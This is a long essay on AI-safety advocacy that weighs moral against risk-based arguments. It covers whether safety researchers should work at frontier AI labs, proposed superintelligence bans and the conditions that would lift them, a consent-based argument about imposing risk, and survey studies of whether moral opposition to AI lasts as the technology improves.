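
Advocates can condemn a technology, a company's conduct or an individual's career choice, and they often switch between these without saying so. Advocates who say "No one should build superintelligence" are asking voters and legislators to support a prohibition. Those who say "Anthropic should not have dropped its pledge" are asking a company to change its behavior, which it could do while continuing to build. Those who say "You should not work there" are asking one person to give up a job now, regardless of the law or what others do.

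Carlsmith accepts much of this criticism but rejects the conclusion about careers. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He also says it was bad that Anthropic used to have secret agreements barring former staff from criticizing it. But he doesn't think this means Anthropic should shut down on its own, let alone that nobody concerned about safety should work there. He and Elmore both want someone to stop the race, but they disagree about what a person should do while it continues.

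Elmore has said that she will not be friends with anyone who works at an AI laboratory, though they can always contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving. She also blames effective altruists who stay friendly with lab employees. One of the people who objected had donated $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts.

Bengio's appeal to individuals is gentler. His open letter of October 8, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He asks readers to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity toward the brink. But he says he does not judge those who stay, and that they have real reasons to, such as access to information and resources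 the public lacks.

Bengio makes a moral appeal but supports it mostly with practical reasons. He thinks people should leave the AI companies because safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and because projects elsewhere need them. One such project is LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that respects human safety instructions, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He is therefore recruiting people as well as warning them. If safety teams began to slow the race, most of his argument for leaving would no longer hold.

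One sentence in the letter sounds like a moral boundary: "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, it would probably also rule out LawZero, since nobody can promise that an advanced AI system carries no risk. Bengio's more defensible claim is that no company or country is currently prepared to build such systems safely.

### Could insiders do more good by staying?

The obvious objection to asking people to leave AI companies is that careful employees may make the companies less dangerous. Carlsmith says a frontier company is unusually well placed to study frightening behavior in the most capable models and publish the results, set an example of good safety practice, and give governments credible evidence of danger. Holden Karnofsky, who also joined Anthropic, argues that if the company dropped out, competitors who don't believe in the risks would be delighted and would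 find it easier to recruit.

Carlsmith concludes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks someone can do good at a company that does harm overall. But he concedes that new employees should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so the good they do in their particular job has to outweigh their contribution to the company's harm.

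Insiders do have some influence, because a warning about a product is much harder to dismiss when it comes from the people building it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for the means to control the pace of AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

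Elmore replies that people who set out to change a company from within badly underestimate how psychologically hard this is. She thinks they quickly adopt the company's outlook and then help each other rationalize it. Coxon's account partly fits this. In a passage Bengio quotes, Coxon describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation," in which people try to make their own work as safe as possible even if they think there is a decent chance that the whole thing spirals out of control. Elmore also expects meaningful technical safety work only after a pause, which would make most of what insiders do now irrelevant.

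A reader of Carlsmith's post made a different criticism, that he had ignored the option of working against the companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. It's worth asking any insider about that option, because even if Anthropic is safer with its safety staff than without them, some of them might have done more good in a government or a campaign. Carlsmith acknowledges this point about the staff in a footnote, and says that much of his own uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

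No one has measured how much risk insiders remove, or how much their presence helps a company recruit staff and reassure the public. A strict moral line would make the measurement unnecessary, because a safety researcher who lowers the risk is still taking part in AI development. Carlsmith answers this only with an intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there. But Elmore's case against insiders is largely that they fail, which is a claim about results. If that claim is wrong, she needs a separate argument that taking part is wrong even when it helps.

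Stigmatizing individuals also has a drawback for the people who do it. Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organization that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are, and can describe from experience what the public cannot see. If a taboo worked as Miller imagined, people like Benton would either never have joined an AI company or would have had trouble getting hired after leaving. The movement would have fewer opponents inside the companies, but it would also have fewer people who could describe what happens there.

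### Is it reasonable to oppose AI categorically?

In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, who led the moralization study, accepts that it could be reasonable to treat AI as wrong whatever the consequences. According to a summary of the essay by her supervisor, Michael Inzlicht, she then asks whether it actually is reasonable, given what we know about AI and about how moralization works. That question applies to all of the targets above.

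Her own study gives a reason for doubt. People who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others, and a single underlying attitude accounted for their views of AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. These uses raise quite different problems. A companion might exploit a lonely person, while a legal tool might invent a precedent. Someone who had judged each use on its merits would probably object to some much more than others. If people opposed AI first and found their reasons later, those reasons deserve some suspicion.

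Defenders of a moral line can fairly reply that the study concerned everyday uses of AI. Someone can ask a chatbot to plan a vacation and still think it wrong to build superintelligence. The origin of a conviction also doesn't settle whether it is correct. Many opponents of slavery were rightly revolted by it before they had worked out an argument, but many people have felt the same certainty, wrongly, that homosexuality is an abomination. Since the feelings are similar, only examining the reasons can distinguish the correct conviction from the mistaken one.

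Critics of AI therefore have to be willing to argue. In an earlier essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello complained that many are not. Elmore, for example, has deliberately withdrawn from debates about tests and timelines. She has some excuse, since the companies have far more money and lobbyists than their critics, and a small organization could spend all its time answering technical questions on the industry's terms. She can reasonably decline to discuss the details of a particular test, but she should still answer anyone who asks why AI is dangerous enough to stop.

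## Prohibitions that state what would lift them

Someone who asks why AI is dangerous enough to stop will probably also ask what would make it safe enough to resume. One group of advocates answers the second question in advance by proposing a firm prohibition with a lifting condition, a stated test that would end the ban. They often argue for the prohibition in moral language.

The best-known example is a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. On October 22, 2025, a group including Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They wanted governments to keep the ban at least until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that "it will be done safely and controllably." The institute published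 *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026, and one of its 33 principles contains almost the same demand.

The small differences in wording could matter. The Declaration requires consensus that developers *can* build superintelligence safely, while the statement requires consensus that they *will*. Suppose researchers find a sound safety method that doubles the cost of training, and companies in a hurry seem likely to skip it. Scientists might then agree that safe development is possible but doubt that it will happen, which would meet the Declaration's scientific test but not the statement's. The statement's phrase "not lifted before" also sets only a minimum, so governments could keep the ban even after both tests were met. The Declaration's "until" suggests that the ban would then end, but its signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so they may not have committed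 to the exact wording.

The Declaration calls human control "non-negotiable" but proposes a prohibition that could end. These positions are consistent if human control is the moral boundary and the prohibition is a way of protecting it. Nobody may give up control, whatever the benefits, but whether superintelligence threatens control is a factual question, and scientists could change their minds about it. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* similarly calls building uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable" but would allow superintelligence once there was broad scientific consensus on safety.

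Some of the Declaration's other rules include no condition for lifting them, such as the rule that developers must not design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve". If self-improving AI turns out to be the quickest route to superintelligence, a company that had won over both scientists and the public would still have to find another route.

### Who would decide?

Neither the statement nor the Declaration names a judge, and even a neutral one would find it hard to decide what counts as scientific consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone developed AI that could outperform humans on all tasks. A campaigner could call that an alarming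 lack of agreement, while a company could point out that most of those surveyed put the chance below 10%.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence is safe without first building it. According to Marketing AI Institute, Ball thinks the ban would require an official institution with permission to build it, controlled by governments that already have armies and police. He considers this the worst possible way to build superintelligence.

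Ball's objection is strong if proof of safety has to come from testing a finished system. But engineers judge many designs before anyone builds them, and Bengio, who signed the October statement, wants scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Judging a design in advance is much harder for AI than for a bridge, because developers cannot reliably predict how a trained model will behave. If experts never agree that an unbuilt system would be safe, a conditional prohibition will in effect be permanent.

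Some other proposals specify who would decide when a prohibition ends. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely, which they say might take decades. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The pause would end once a new federal agency had set safety rules, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Another Sanders bill, which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* describes, would halt data center construction until Congress passes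 AI legislation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, instead wants to delay superintelligence to a set date, 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

| Proposal | What would end the restriction | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in, at a minimum | Not stated |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | Not stated |
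| Draft treaty | Safe development becomes possible | Executive Council, initially the US and China |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Safety rules and a review process are in place | New federal agency |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Nothing | Nobody, unless Congress repeals it |
| Data center moratorium | Congress passes AI legislation | Congress |
| AI Futures Project delay | The year 2040 arrives | Nobody |

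Tests that are easy to apply tend to be weaker evidence of safety. Anyone can check whether an agency has issued rules, but the rules may be weak, and 2040 could come before anyone has learned to control superintelligence. Scientific consensus is closer to what advocates care about, but people could argue for years about whether it exists. An if-then protocol avoids some of this by specifying a test of what a model can do, but no one can run that test until the model has been built.

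### Is public buy-in about risk?

If scientists unanimously declared superintelligence safe, but 70% of voters still didn't want it because they expected to lose their jobs or disliked the idea of machines running their society, the prohibition would stay under either text. Some of these voters might distrust the scientists, which would be a judgment about risk. But the others would have the same power to keep the ban, so public buy-in is mainly a condition about who is entitled to decide. Another principle in the Declaration requires "democratic support" for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society.

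The condition is also hard to measure. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely US voters agreed with the Declaration's prohibition on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. The question combined scientific consensus with public support, so the result doesn't show how many people would drop the ban on the basis of scientific consensus alone. Support among American voters also doesn't establish support in other countries, which would share the danger.

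An organization that campaigns for the prohibition would also be a poor choice to run the poll that decides whether to lift it. With the October statement, the institute released a survey in which only 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone who was undecided or wanted a few light rules as an opponent of the race. A company that wanted the ban lifted could interpret poll results just as loosely.

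### A categorical ban defended on grounds of risk

ControlAI, whose case for a ban is entirely about risk, wants countries to prevent the creation of superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere". In a September 2026 *Time* article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Miotti (2026) gives his reasons more fully in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Engineers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, so even the developers don't understand how the systems work. There is no technical solution in sight for keeping humans in control of AI vastly more capable than they are. Governments can still enforce a ban, because nearly all the most advanced chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which depends on machines from one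 Dutch company, and large data centers are visible by satellite. But within a few years, better algorithms and more efficient hardware might make superintelligence cheap enough to build in secret.

Miotti states no lifting condition, but his argument implies one. If the ban is necessary because nobody can control superintelligence, a proven method of control would remove much of the case for it. He anticipates this, arguing that even if one brilliant scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. So he would presumably require both a method of control and a way to make everyone use it before lifting the ban, which is close to the October statement's "will be done". He and ControlAI also endorsed the Declaration, which states a condition explicitly, so their position may be less categorical than it sounds.

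ControlAI also drafted the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, and that the government declined.

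People who support a permanent ban may not expect to support it forever. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Scholz thought a ban on superintelligence development would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a good reason to vote for a long ban but doesn't justify making it permanent.

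A ban with no lifting condition also depends more on its definitions. The October signatories worried about AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some existing models arguably qualify already. If Congress passed that definition and later thought it too broad, it would have to amend the law, because no test result would release a harmless system from the ban.

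### Risk without consent

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complained when the October statement came out that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity whether this was OK. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him alongside several other signatories. His complaint suggests an argument that is both a moral claim and a risk claim:

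1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
2. Developing superintelligence now would expose everyone to a serious risk of death.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. So developing superintelligence now is wrong.

The principle about consent is moral, and no experiment could refute it, but how dangerous superintelligence would be and whether people have agreed to it are empirical questions. The argument is therefore useful to a movement whose members disagree about framing, because someone can call AI development wrong and still say what evidence would change their mind.

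The argument does not fully support the October statement, however. It gives no reason to prohibit superintelligence if the technology is safe, even if the public objects, or if everyone has freely agreed to the danger. Either condition would be enough to lift the prohibition, but the statement requires both. Its supporters therefore need a further reason. They could say that a safe superintelligence would still transform people's lives, so the public should have a say. They could also say that public buy-in is not the same as consent, because a majority cannot consent for the minority or for children.

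The argument weakens as the probability of catastrophe falls. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how unlikely a harm must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates anyone's rights, and doubted that theories of natural rights could draw that line in a principled way. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid driving, flying planes over houses, going to work with a cold, and many other ordinary activities.

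Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who studies risk, argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, unless the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from cars, the state licenses drivers, and insurers compensate victims. AI development looks worse because a few companies create the danger and largely decide how much of it to accept, and nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. The companies' best reply is that billions of people might gain from better medicine and cheaper goods. Those gains could make the system advantageous to the people exposed if the risk were low enough, but they wouldn't by themselves make it fair.

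Hansson's test still doesn't provide a number. Scher and colleagues look for one in existing practice. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that governments routinely require strict safeguards, as in the nuclear industry, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. By that standard, even a risk between 0.01% and 0.1% would call for strict safeguards, though not necessarily a ban.

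At very low probabilities, the consent argument can fail before a pure risk claim does. Traffic kills more than one American in 10,000 every year. If the chance of an AI catastrophe fell to one in 100,000, someone who relied only on consent would struggle to explain why AI development was wrong and driving was not. Someone who counted future generations might value the loss at a million times the benefit of going ahead, and would then keep the ban until the chance fell below one in a million.

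### What a delay costs the living

Many effective altruists also count future generations to justify delaying AI. Far more people could live in the future than are alive today, so even a small reduction in the chance of losing that future seems worth years of waiting. In an online debate among effective altruists, one writer argued that utilitarians, who try to maximize well-being or satisfied preferences no matter whose they are, have no reason to accept the assumptions this standard case depends on.

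An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing behind, but AI systems that killed everyone would remain, and they might have well-being or preferences of their own. The writer did not think that outcome would be fine. But utilitarians traditionally give no special weight to a species, so they cannot simply assume that an AI civilization would be worth less than a human one. Someone who treats the loss of humanity as the loss of nearly all future value may be favoring humans for their own sake.

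If the distant future doesn't decide the question, the interests of people alive today count for much more, and a delay could harm them. The writer supposed that AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it, lowering everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. But about 68 million people would die each year during the pause, or 680 million people, which is 8.3% of the world's population. If AI-enabled medicine would have saved them, the pause would lead to about eight times as many deaths as it can be expected to prevent.

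That last assumption is very generous to AI, since it means the new medicine would prevent every death in the world from the day the pause begins. If the medicine would have prevented one death in ten, the pause would lead to the deaths of 0.83% of the population, slightly fewer people than it would be expected to save. The result also depends on the risk estimate. Even if AI would have prevented every death, a pause that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would be worth it. The writer's main opponent agreed that the arithmetic holds for people who give future lives no weight and expect a pause to remove less than about one percentage point of risk a year. The opponent expected a pause to remove more, and thought there were ways to slow AI down without holding back medical research as much.

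Other replies questioned the value of AI civilizations, arguing that it would be rash to count AIs as replacements for people when nobody knows whether they will be sentient or whether their preferences will matter morally. The writer thought the same uncertainty meant that AIs might turn out to matter more than humans. Critics answered that people share genes and culture with their descendants, and therefore many values, but that there is much less reason to expect AIs to share human values. One critic accepted the charge of caring about human civilization for its own sake.

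That seems a reasonable answer for most advocates of a ban, because few of them claim to be utilitarians. The consent argument is not utilitarian either. But people who would die during a delay have not consented to it, and defenders of the argument have to address that. They can reply that exposing someone to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one. Many people believe that, but it is another moral premise, which the writer would be entitled to reject.

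### Convictions that respond to evidence

Inzlicht, who supervised the study of AI moralization, thinks people should moralize as little as possible. When they do, he wants them to judge by consequences and respond to evidence, which he contrasts with the consequence insensitivity his group measured. He accepts that some absolute rules are necessary, but thinks they easily lead people astray.

A policy can express a responsive conviction by stating what would lift its prohibition, but signing the policy doesn't prove that someone holds one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin also quotes, said the October statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore signed the same statement but called the creation of superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary"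 as well as too dangerous.

Proof that people could control superintelligence would presumably satisfy Russell. It might also answer Moore's moral objection, if that objection is about control, but it would not show that anyone needs the technology. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, Moore could still oppose it under the terms he signed by trying to persuade the public to withhold its buy-in.

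## Whether moral opposition lasts as AI improves

Much of the case for moral language depends on whether people who think AI is morally wrong would keep opposing it as it improved. If they would, even after seeing better products and reassuring evidence, advocates have a reason to encourage moral opposition, even if doing so sets them back elsewhere.

Two studies of Americans have come close to testing whether moral opposition lasts as AI improves, and their results seem at first to conflict. Psychologists led by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello found that most people who oppose a use of AI say they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School found that support for automating jobs nearly doubles when people imagine AI that does the work better and more cheaply.

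### Opponents who say they would not budge

Oldemburgo de Mello's group measured the moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained more of it than those about vaccines or genetically modified food, according to a summary of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. Because headlines may not reflect what the public thinks, the group also surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions.

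Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of these opponents said their view "would not budge even if the benefits grew and the risks shrank" (consequence insensitivity), according to Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), which announces a talk by Michael Inzlicht. Most also held that a little of the practice is as wrong as a lot (quantity insensitivity) and that it is wrong everywhere, even where people accept it (universalism).

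These absolute opponents could still be a small part of the public. If just over half of each application's opponents gave the absolute answer, absolute opponents would be about 3% of all participants for the least opposed application and 22% for the most opposed.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reached more cautious conclusions as it was expanded. An early version, with two studies and four applications, found that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits. It did not report this for the fourth application, apparently chatbots. It concluded that moral attitudes come first and shape people's later arguments about AI's effects. The fullest version, which adds the headlines and a test of behavior, concludes that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature".

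That version also reports that people who moralized AI usually justified their opposition in practical terms. Inzlicht takes this as a sign that they are rationalizing a feeling. Many may be, but someone who opposes AI art because it takes work from illustrators may simply care about them, and might change their mind if AI companies started paying illustrators. The surveys can't easily distinguish this person from someone who would then find another objection.

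In the announcement of his talk, Inzlicht also says that moralization makes a person "ignore evidence". The survey answers can't show this, because they are people's predictions of how they would react to good news. Someone who has never seen AI do anything they value may find it easy to say that no benefit would matter.

### Asking everyone to imagine a better AI

Friis and Riley published *Performance or Principle*, a working paper, in October 2025. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated ten random occupations, saying whether AI should assist the workers or fully automate their core tasks. They answered first for AI's current capabilities, and then imagining that it could outperform people at a much lower cost.

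In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), most raters supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI. With the imagined AI, the figure rose to 58%, or about 266 more occupations. Support for AI that merely assists workers was already at 94% and rose only to nearly 96%.

The 30% and 58% are shares of occupations, not people. An occupation where support rises from 49% to 51% moves into the supported group, as does one where it rises from 10% to 90%. So the number of supported occupations could nearly double even if most people changed their minds about only a few occupations. The order of the questions may also have exaggerated the change. A participant who has just rejected automating a job and is then told to imagine a machine that beats people at it may feel that the researchers expect a different answer.

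Friis and Riley also wanted to know which jobs people would protect from AI however good it became, so they built a scale of moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is inherently wrong. As Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) explain in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, participants responded to seven statements, including one that the job should stay "off-limits to machines" however good AI gets, and another about feeling betrayed on finding out that AI was doing the job. Friis and Riley averaged each participant's responses about an occupation into a score from 1 to 7, then averaged the scores of everyone who had rated it. They called an occupation morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average lay above the midpoint of 4, morally permissible if the whole interval lay below 4, and ambivalent if the interval included 4.

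*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) found that using AI was considered repugnant in about 12% of occupations. Clergy had the highest repugnance score, at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86) and marriage and family therapists (5.64). File clerks had the lowest, at 2.17. The Harvard Business School article also lists funeral directors, athletes and artists among the protected occupations.

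The 12% depends partly on the size of the survey. With 23,570 ratings spread over 940 occupations, each had only about 25 raters. If their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 (an assumed figure), the margin of error would be about 0.6, and an occupation with an average of 4.5 would count as ambivalent. With ten times as many raters, it would probably count as repugnant. A larger survey would therefore probably move occupations out of the ambivalent category in both directions, even if no one's opinion changed.

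### How both findings can be true

Friis and Riley asked everyone about each occupation, while Oldemburgo de Mello's finding covers only people who already opposed an application. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 people oppose automating a job. Of those 60, 35 would oppose it however good the AI became, and 25 would accept it if the AI worked well enough. Once it does, support rises from 40 to 65 and the job moves into the supported group, even though 58% of the original opponents still oppose automating it. A researcher could therefore truthfully report either that most opponents would never change their minds or that better AI had produced majority support.

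The second report matters more to a legislature in this case, because the 35 who remain have lost the vote, however loud and committed they may be.

The choice of examples probably widened the gap. Romantic companions and art resemble the jobs in Friis and Riley's protected group, such as therapists and artists. A list that also includes file clerks and transportation planners will contain more work that people are happy to hand over to AI.

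The questions also invited different answers. A statement that something is wrong "no matter what" makes it easy to sound absolute. *Why (not) use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) instead prompted people to qualify their answers. It asked 197 people whether companies should develop AI for ten uses, half of them jobs and half personal health services. Each participant judged five of the uses. They then had to complete a sentence saying that, contrary to their first answer, the system should or should not be developed "if...".

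About half of the answers mentioned how well the system worked, 40% mentioned how people would use it, and 36% mentioned effects on society, such as job losses (an answer could mention several). Only 7% offered no condition, for example because the participant would not change their mind. In the moralization study, by contrast, a majority of opponents were immovable, but the two figures aren't comparable because Mun and colleagues included supporters as well as opponents, and people given half a sentence tend to complete it. The true share of immovable opponents could lie anywhere between what the two methods suggest.

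The supporters' answers suggest that support for AI can be fragile too. One participant favored an AI lifestyle coach because it might improve people's health, but would reverse that judgment if "it caused harm to even one person". That participant might withdraw support after a single well-publicized death, even if the average product had improved.

Some opponents asked for limits on AI's role rather than a better AI. One would have accepted using AI to help determine who qualifies for government support if it only read and screened applications and people made the decisions, a condition that greater accuracy alone would not have met.

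### Objections that better performance leaves in place

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to predict which uses people reject. They gave 589 Americans short descriptions from a list of 100 uses and treatments of AI. For each one, participants ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability) and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7.

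The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 items, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. People may have partly chosen answers to fit their overall opinion, so the researchers repeated the analysis, giving equal weight to the perceptions of those who accepted and those who rejected each use. The five qualities still predicted 46.6% on this much stricter test.

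Uses that are about equally unpopular can be unpopular for very different reasons.

| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Beneficial | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surgery with no human doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 63% | 49% |
| Romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 97% | 12% |
| Justifying a personal decision by citing AI advice | 2.08 | 34% | 5% | 67% | 81% |
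| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 62% | 64% |

An excellent record would answer the most common objection to a surgical robot, that it is risky. As a rough estimate, the weights that Eriksson and colleagues calculated for organizational uses imply that the robot's rating would rise from 1.90 to about 3.5 if nobody thought it risky any more, still on the unacceptable side of 4. If everyone also saw a benefit, the rating would reach about 4.2, although the estimate for benefit is uncertain. For the romantic robot, removing the perceived risk adds only 0.4, using the weights for personal uses. These weights come from comparing different uses at one moment, so they may not describe what happens when a single use improves.

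Still, the pattern fits Friis and Riley's. Making a machine more competent can resolve the complaint that it makes mistakes, but not obviously the complaint that nobody is responsible for what it does. It may make that lack of responsibility worse if people stop checking the machine's work.

Mun and colleagues found something similar in the reasons people gave. They separated cost-benefit reasons from rule-based ones, which treat the act itself as right or wrong. Rule-based reasons were most common for an AI elementary school teacher, which 38 of 100 participants wanted developed, and rare for AI computer support, which 83 wanted. When people reject a use of AI, they are more likely to cite rules. The rules may have led them to reject it, or they may have cited the rules afterward to justify their decision.

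Moral objections may also weaken without anyone renouncing them. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own work and found that they accepted AI for some tasks but not others. One academic would let AI pull out the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer accepted using AI to extend an existing promotional image, but thought that using it to make a whole show poster took away the integrity of art. Someone who distinguishes between tasks in this way can sincerely keep the same principle while gradually accepting AI for more of them.

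### Has opposition lasted so far?

All of these findings are about imagined improvements in AI. Riley warns that people easily approve of automation in a thought experiment but may be less comfortable once it starts happening. If he is right, better AI could create opposition as well as remove it, since a machine is more threatening once it can do someone's job.

News headlines give a little evidence that moral opposition lasts as AI improves. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that moral language about AI surged in headlines after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT, which were both jumps in what AI could do. But those headlines stop in 2024, and a surge after a launch doesn't show how long readers held their opinions.

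Oldemburgo de Mello's group also gave some of their participants a grading task, 75 and 573 days after the original surveys, in which using AI would have benefited them. Those who had moralized AI more used it less. This is the best evidence here that moral opposition lasts, because AI improved a great deal over those 573 days.

Early moralization scores can predict who will be most reluctant later even if everyone's opposition has weakened. Suppose three people score 6, 4 and 2 on moralization, and a year later they score 3, 2 and 1. Everyone's opposition has halved, but the early scores still predict perfectly who will be most reluctant. To find out whether the level of opposition had changed, the researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions again and compare the answers.

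Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI judged its uses more acceptable, with a modest correlation of 0.22. The link held for nearly all the individual uses, including those that organizations choose and the public merely encounters. The uses people had the most experience with were also the most accepted. The researchers suggest a feedback loop, in which people try what they find acceptable and then accept it more. If that is right, opposition to widely used products should decline. But a survey taken at one time would show the same correlations if experience changed nobody's mind and opponents avoided AI.

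AI has already improved at driving. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* reports that people who read every serious crash report for the robotaxi company Waymo blamed its cars for only one or two of the 30 to 40 crashes in each six-month period. Yet when The Argument asked Americans whether their city or town should allow or ban self-driving cars, 41% wanted a ban and 28% wanted to allow them. So a good safety record has not been enough for majority support. The poll doesn't show whether the 41% had a moral objection, had never heard of the record, or were worried about taxi drivers.

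The two American studies of genetically modified food cover a longer period, but they don't show whether moral opposition lasts. Consequence-insensitive people made up 71% of opponents in the 2016 study and 81% in the 2025 study. The samples differed, so the rise may mean nothing. Even a real rise could happen while opposition weakened. If 60 people oppose a technology and 36 of them are consequence-insensitive, the share is 60%. If 15 of the others change their minds, the same 36 people make up 80% of the remaining opponents. Advocates should therefore be wary of any survey in which opponents seem to be getting more principled.

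Repeated surveys avoid some of these problems if they report the level of opposition each time. The Sentience Institute, a research organization, asked Americans almost identical questions in 2021 and 2023. But it was tracking whether people thought AI systems deserved moral consideration and how threatening they found them, which is not the same as whether they opposed building them. The institute also cautions against reading much into two waves. Even if opposition held steady at 40% of the public, half of the original opponents could have changed their minds and been replaced by an equal number of new ones. Only a panel, which surveys the same people each time, can show whether individuals keep their convictions.

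Experimenters could also do better than asking a single question about a perfect AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measures principled opposition by asking whether people agree, for example, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. The paper acknowledges that to detect opposition that depends on results, researchers would need to ask questions that vary the weapons' performance, legality or harm to civilians.

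In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alex Chan and Melisa Kurtis registered a plan to test whether opposition to AI weapons and AI judges lasts as the systems improve. They would offer about 1,500 US adults a 1% improvement over human decision-makers, then larger improvements, up to 100%, for those who keep refusing. Anyone who rejects every offer on every measure would count as a "never-switcher". Participants would also decide whether to change a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against such systems, and would give up some or all of a small bonus if they changed it. The registration contains no results. The results should estimate absolute opposition better than a "no matter what" statement or a question about a single imagined machine, but they won't show what people do over the years.

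### From everyday AI to a pause

Neither of the two main studies asked about restricting frontier development, and moral opposition to a use of AI is quite different from support for such restrictions. Someone could detest AI art, for example, and see no need for a pause.

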